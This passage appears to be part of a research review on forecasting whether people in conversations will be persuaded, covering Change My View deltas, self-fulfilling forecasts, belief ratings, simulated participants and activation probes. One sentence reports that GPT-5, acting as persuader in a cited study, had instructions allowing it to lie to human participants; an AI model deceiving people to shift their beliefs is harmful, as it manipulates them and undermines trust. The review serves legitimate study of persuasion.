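This is closely related to Augenblick and Rabin's test. If the simulated replies are realistic and the forecasts are consistent, the variance is the expected squared change in the forecast at the next message. The sum of these variances over every message from both people should average p(1 − p), so a conversation can't be highly pivotal at every message. The average of the ten forecasts should also equal the present forecast, which would be an easy check on the forecaster.

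In 1,000 past conversations, half of which the person in crisis had abandoned, counsellors took an average of 102.0 seconds to reply at the most pivotal tenth of moments and 94.5 seconds at the least pivotal tenth. The method doesn't use response times, so the difference suggests that counsellors also sensed that the pivotal moments were important. These moments often followed a message in which someone asked for advice or wrote that they didn't know what to do. Less pivotal moments tended to follow thanks or routine background information. The forecaster was right about 73% of conversations.

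In conversations that ended well, the forecast usually improved after the counsellor's reply at a pivotal moment, and in abandoned ones it usually got worse. This doesn't show that the replies caused the change, because any informative forecast tends to move towards the eventual outcome. In the invented example above, the second forecast averages 43% in the discussions that end in a delta and 24% in the rest, although nobody in the example chose a better or worse reply. Nguyen and colleagues say they have not established a causal link. Their analysis was retrospective, and no counsellor saw a score during a conversation. They note that signalling pivotal moments to participants could change their behaviour and perhaps the outcome.

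### When a forecast changes the outcome

Suppose 100 discussions each have a 70% chance of ending in an attack, and a tool correctly forecasts 70% for each. If nobody sees the forecasts, about 70 end in an attack. If the participants see them and soften their replies, perhaps only 35 do. Because the forecasts helped prevent attacks, they now look 35 percentage points too high, and their expected Brier score rises from 0.21 to 0.35, which is worse than always forecasting 50%.

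Retraining on the new outcomes could make things worse. The model would learn to forecast 35% for these discussions, which is below ConvoWizard's warning threshold of 55%, so the warnings would stop and the attack rate would return to 70%. No forecast can be calibrated in this example, because the attack rate is 35% when the forecast is above 55% and triggers a warning, and 70% otherwise.

A calibrated forecast may exist if people respond gradually to the number they see. Suppose the tool always displays its forecast and the attack rate is 70% minus half that forecast. A forecast of about 47% then produces an attack rate of about 47%. But a participant who reads it as the risk of carrying on as before would underestimate that risk, which is 70% if everyone ignores the forecast.

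Forecasts of persuasion can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose the real chance of a delta is 20% in each of 100 discussions, but the challengers see a model's forecast of 10%. If half of them give up at once, only about ten deltas follow, and the model appears well calibrated. Showing posters a forecast that they will probably change their minds could make them either more open to persuasion or more resistant to it.

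Nobody in a finished conversation saw the forecast, so tests on finished conversations avoid this problem but can't show how the model will perform once people do see it. A live study can record every forecast and randomly hide some of them, as ConvoWizard did. The discussions with hidden forecasts show whether the probabilities are right when nobody acts on them, and comparing their outcomes with those of the other discussions shows the effect of displaying the forecasts.

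Such a study would have to be much larger than ConvoWizard's. If 20% of discussions turned hostile without the tool, 334 discussions in each group would be enough to reliably detect only drops of about nine percentage points or more. Hiding a forecast also doesn't completely remove the tool's influence, because someone who has learned from earlier warnings to ask more questions may keep doing so when no warning appears.

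## What participants report about their own beliefs

A live study with hidden forecasts still has to score them against some record of the outcome. On Change My View, that record is the delta, which is a public statement rather than a measurement of what the poster believes. Some researchers have measured belief more directly by asking people to rate their own, in one case after every message.

### What a delta leaves out

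Freeborn and colleagues distinguish reversals, in which posters abandon their original view, from modifications, in which they qualify it, and concessions, in which they grant good points without fully changing their minds. Any of these might earn the same mark, a delta. Freeborn and colleagues also warn that deltas probably underrepresent partial, private and delayed changes. Guo, Zhang and Singh (2020) note in *In Opinion Holders' Shoes* that the forum cannot measure how far a view has moved or force anyone to award a delta.

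A poster's explanation for awarding a delta doesn't always make clear what changed. *Persuasive Influence Detection* (Hidey and McKeown, 2018) includes a discussion whose poster argued that nations are just lines on a map. A challenger replied that social conventions give people a structure they need, even if the conventions aren't strictly real. The poster awarded a delta because the reply raised "points I can't answer". The poster may have changed their mind, or may only have admitted losing the argument.

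In a discussion that Guo and colleagues reproduce, another poster called random encounters a bad feature of video games. After a comment compared them to gambling, which many people enjoy, the poster felt sentimental about them and no longer quite wanted them to disappear, but may still have thought them a bad feature. An earlier challenger had also said that people liked random encounters, but the poster had ignored the point. Guo and colleagues think that several comments contributed to the change and the last one got the credit.

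A delta shows when the poster acknowledged a change of mind, which may be later than the change itself. Suppose a poster changes their mind at turn 4 but awards the delta at turn 9. A forecaster who sees the first six turns then has to predict whether the poster will acknowledge a change that has already happened.

### How missing deltas distort the scores

Suppose 40 out of 100 posters change their minds, but only 30 of them award a delta, so the archive records 30 successes. A forecaster who gives every discussion a 40% chance is right about how many people change their minds, but appears to be ten percentage points too high. Scored against deltas, these forecasts have a Brier score of 0.22, compared with 0.21 for always forecasting 30%, so the skill score is about −5%. Post-hoc scaling would lower the forecasts to 30%, making them more accurate for deltas but less accurate for changed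 minds.

In general, the proportion of discussions with a delta is

qr + (1 − q)f,

where q is the proportion of posters who change their minds, r is the proportion of those who award a delta, and f is the proportion of unpersuaded posters who award one anyway, perhaps out of politeness. In the example, q is 0.4, r is 0.75 and f is 0. If f were one in six, ten unpersuaded posters would award deltas and the total would be back at 40. The forecaster would then look perfectly calibrated although 20 of the 100 labels were wrong.

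Uneven reporting can also make a model seem able to predict who will be persuaded when it can't. For example, every poster might have a 40% chance of changing their mind, but half of them might always award a delta when they do, while the rest award one only half the time. Deltas would then appear in 40% of the first group's discussions and 20% of the second's. A model that told the groups apart and forecast those rates would have a skill of about 5% at predicting deltas, even though every poster is equally likely to be persuaded.

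None of this matters for predicting public acknowledgements alone. For studying belief, the size of the problem depends on r and f, which the archive doesn't show. Researchers could estimate them by asking posters privately after a discussion, and again some weeks later to catch delayed changes.

### Ratings after every message

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) analyses 255 rounds, in each of which one person discussed one claim with OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each person rated their agreement with the claim from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after every message from GPT-5, and at the end. GPT-5 argued for the claim if the person's first rating was 50 or below, and against it otherwise.

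Most conversations lasted exactly four turns, but those about a decision in the participant's own life, such as leaving a job for a less stressful one, could last up to ten. Participants in the typed, spoken and personal-decision conversations all moved significantly further towards GPT-5's side than the control group, which had only nine members and discussed an unrelated topic.

The researchers used a clustering program to sort the 84 people who discussed the claim "Social media are making people stupid" into two groups by how their ratings changed over time. One group of 44 barely moved, ending about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side on average. The other 40 ended about 44 points closer. They moved a long way early in the conversation, drifted partly back, and then levelled off. The average shift for all 84 was about 23 points, which describes neither group well.

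The program had to produce two groups, so it would have split people even if the shifts had been spread evenly from none to very large. Moore and colleagues say that the amount of movement largely determined the grouping and that finer differences will need more data. At least 54 of the 84 participants began at 65 or above, and people who began higher were more likely to be in the group that moved, perhaps partly because they had more room to move down.

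Ratings let a researcher choose the outcome after collecting the data. Someone who goes from 90 to 60 counts as a success if the outcome is a shift of at least 20 points, but not if it is crossing 50, because they still agree with the claim. But asking people repeatedly may alter their answers, for instance if they stick to their previous number. The conversations also differ from those on Change My View. GPT-5 wrote no more than about 300 characters at a time, and its instructions allowed it to lie.

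### Cutting before or after the belief moves

A hypothetical participant rates their belief in a claim at 80, then at 40, 45, 55 and 55 after each of four messages arguing against it. If a rating below 50 counts as a change of mind, this person has changed their mind after the first message but not by the end. A delta awarded after the first message would stay on record, but the conversation would count as a failure if judged by the final rating.

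If the conversation is cut off before the first message, the forecaster has to predict whose beliefs will change at all. After that message, much of the change may already have happened, and the person's reply may reveal it. A researcher who has participants' belief ratings can separate recognising a past change from predicting a future one by asking the forecaster to estimate both the person's belief at the cutoff and how much it will change afterwards.

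The drift back after a large early shift in ratings would make it harder to forecast from the early part of a conversation, but the size of the drift is uncertain because ratings contain some random error. A group selected for large early shifts will include people whose early ratings were extreme by chance, and their later ratings would tend to move back even if their beliefs had not changed. Testing whether a large early shift predicts a partial reversal would require a new sample.

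### Models in the role of the person being persuaded

Human ratings are expensive, so researchers often have a language model play the participant instead. Moore and colleagues compared real participants with models simply prompted to take this role. GPT-5.4 scored the conversations and ratings from 0 to 100 on how human they seemed. Real people averaged 80.0, and an ordinary prompted model averaged 64.7.

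The researchers' own simulator averaged 81.3. It keeps a small network of connected beliefs about each claim. For example, the belief that short videos reduce people's attention span makes it more plausible that social media make people stupid. After each message, a language model identifies the separate arguments, and an explicit rule adjusts the probabilities of the beliefs they affect. A language model then writes the reply.

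Two further tests show a flaw in the prompted models. In one, the persuader only repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. An ordinary prompted model moved about 8 percentage points more in response to repetition than to GPT-5's arguments, while the belief network moved about 7 points less. In an extreme case about internet censorship, repetition moved the prompted model by 89 points and real arguments moved it by 0.3. No human participants faced the repetitive persuader, so the test relies on the reasonable assumption that repetition alone would have little effect on them.

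The other test compared how far arguments for and against the same claim moved a model, starting from equally strong opposing beliefs. The two movements differed by an average of about 15 points for the ordinary prompted model and 8 for the belief network. A prompted model that also had a description of the network did worst, at about 24 points. Its belief that people with felony convictions should regain the vote rose from 1% to 93% when GPT-5 argued for this, but stayed at 99% when GPT-5 argued against it.

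Comparing only final beliefs doesn't reveal these faults. The researchers started each of the three simulators from a real participant's beliefs and compared the simulated final beliefs with those of similar people. The average error was between 0.143 and 0.145 for all three simulators, and 0.151 when one person's final beliefs were used to predict another's. These differences are too small to favour any simulator.

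Training a forecaster on conversations with prompted models would be risky, because the forecaster would learn how often those models give in and what persuades them. The simulators also ranked six persuaders differently. The one that only repeated the claim came second with the ordinary prompted model and last with the belief network. These results concern models acting as the person, and a model that imitates people badly might still be good at forecasting whether they will change their minds.

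### Reading persuasion from a model's activations

A forecaster's written answer is not the only place to look for evidence about a conversation. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) used activations from Meta's Llama 3.2 3B to estimate whether the person in a conversation had been persuaded. Their tool was a linear probe, a small statistical model that takes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a probability:

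P(persuaded) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).

Here h is the list of activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The researchers trained the probe on roughly 100 successful and 100 unsuccessful conversations written by GPT-4o, then applied it to test conversations after every turn, using only the text up to that point. This amounts to a partial-conversation test at each turn, except that they measured AUC and not calibration.

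They tested the probe on the charity dialogues and on DailyPersuasion, a collection of conversations between language models.

| | Charity dialogues | DailyPersuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | People | Language models |
| Typical length | 20 turns | 10 turns |
| Probe most accurate | Turns 8 to 12 | Last one or two turns |
| Where GPT-4.1 located the persuasion | Mostly middle turns | Mostly the final turn |

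On DailyPersuasion, the probe did poorly for most of the conversation but separated successes from failures perfectly by the second-to-last turn. The simulated targets usually stay sceptical until the end and then agree. In the charity dialogues, people tend to say whether they will donate around the middle, and the probe was most accurate then and much less accurate before turn 8. The probe therefore mainly detected decisions that people had already announced, and gave little advance notice.

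The probe's accuracy also fell after the middle of the charity dialogues. In one failed appeal, the predicted probability of persuasion dropped sharply when the target said they chose their own charities, then rose when the speakers wished each other a nice day. An ideal forecaster would not get worse on average with more text, since it could ignore the pleasantries. Asking the same Llama model directly produced peaks at nearly the same turns, so the probe's main advantage was speed once the activations were available.

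Some of the test data is a little doubtful. Most of the charity dialogues ended in a donation, so Jaipersaud and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write more dialogues that ended without one, and differences between human and machine writing may have affected the scores. GPT-4 labeled the outcomes in DailyPersuasion, and its labels agreed well with a manual check of 50 conversations.

The difference in timing matters when conversations are cut at random points. The first half of a DailyPersuasion conversation usually doesn't include the decision, but the first half of a charity dialogue may.

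### Predicting how participants feel

Sicilia and Alikhani removed the public announcement altogether. In the 2025 published version of *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind*, they tested whether eight language models could predict a rating of one person's feelings from a conversation. The conversations were negotiations over camping supplies, video calls between strangers from the CANDOR collection, and conversations about bookings from the MultiWOZ collection. The negotiators rated their own satisfaction, and the strangers rated how much they liked each other. Outside crowdworkers rated how satisfied the user seemed in the booking conversations, so those ratings aren't self-reports.

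To turn a rating m into a probability, the researchers calculated

P = P(m > M),

where M is a rating drawn at random from the same collection. If 27% of all ratings are lower than a person's own, P is 27%. The prompt describes this as how certain the person is of liking their partner "more than would occur by chance". It is really a measure of how strong the feeling is compared with other people's. Someone can be completely certain that they like a stranger only slightly.

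In one negotiation in the paper, a person accepted a division of the supplies by saying "Sounds fair", but their satisfaction was only 11%. Llama 3.1 70B had predicted 40%. Negotiators have reason to hide disappointment, just as strangers have reason to be polite.

Without adjustment, the forecasts had an average squared error nearly five times that of always giving the average rating. Scaling the log-odds, which had helped in the 2024 tests, still left them much less accurate than that baseline. A straight-line adjustment fitted on 100 labelled examples made them slightly more accurate than the baseline. The table shows the percentage of variance explained by the adjusted forecasts for the seven models that gave direct forecasts.

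| Conversations | Source of the rating | Average of seven models | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video calls | Participants | 0.5% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| Camping negotiations | Participants | 2.0% | 3.9% | Not measured |
| Bookings | Crowdworkers | 4.2% | 6.8% | Not measured |

The best result came from GPT-4o on the bookings, where it explained 6.8% of the variance. That reduces the typical error by only about 3.5%. Every model in the table explained less than 4% of the variance in participants' own ratings. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, although the human result suggests that part of the difficulty comes from the conversations themselves.

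The 2.7% comes from people's guesses about how much their conversation partner liked them, after the same straight-line adjustment. These people had seen and heard their partner for the whole call. The models had only the first 5,000 tokens of each transcript, and transcripts averaged about 11,000. The best model still came close to the human figure, but both were close to zero.

Sicilia and Alikhani also tested whether models could predict how far off one person's guess about another was. If someone puts their partner's liking at 70% and the partner rates it at 40%, the error is +30 points. The best method explained only 0.3% of the variance in these errors. The models' forecasts clustered near zero, which would mean that each person had guessed the other's feelings almost correctly. A model with the same weakness might treat a challenger's confidence that the poster is changing their mind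 as justified.

### The missing human benchmark

There appears to be no published study in which people read part of a conversation and give a probability that someone will change their mind. Without human forecasts to compare against, it is hard to tell whether the Llama forecasts had negative skill on Change My View because the models misread the discussions or because the discussions contained few clues.

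The closest comparisons use other tasks. In the pilot study by Tan and colleagues, readers guessed no better than chance from opening posts. Hidey and McKeown report that their program predicted persuasion better than novice readers did, with an AUC of 0.82. Because the program was given the original post and all of a challenger's replies, the result doesn't show how well people or programs would predict before the argument was complete.

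Guo and colleagues had 29 US military reservists rate the persuasiveness of comments in 72 discussions on a scale from 1 to 5. The 102 comments that had won deltas averaged 3.42, and the 2,844 others averaged 3.18. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, a comment with a delta would get a higher rating than one without it a little under 60% of the time. The raters agreed only moderately with one another. But they were asked how persuasive each comment was in general, not how likely it was to persuade the original poster.

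A usable benchmark would give people the same partial conversations and base rate as the model, and ask them for a probability before any delta appears. It would also need several hundred discussions, because chance affects comparisons more in smaller samples.
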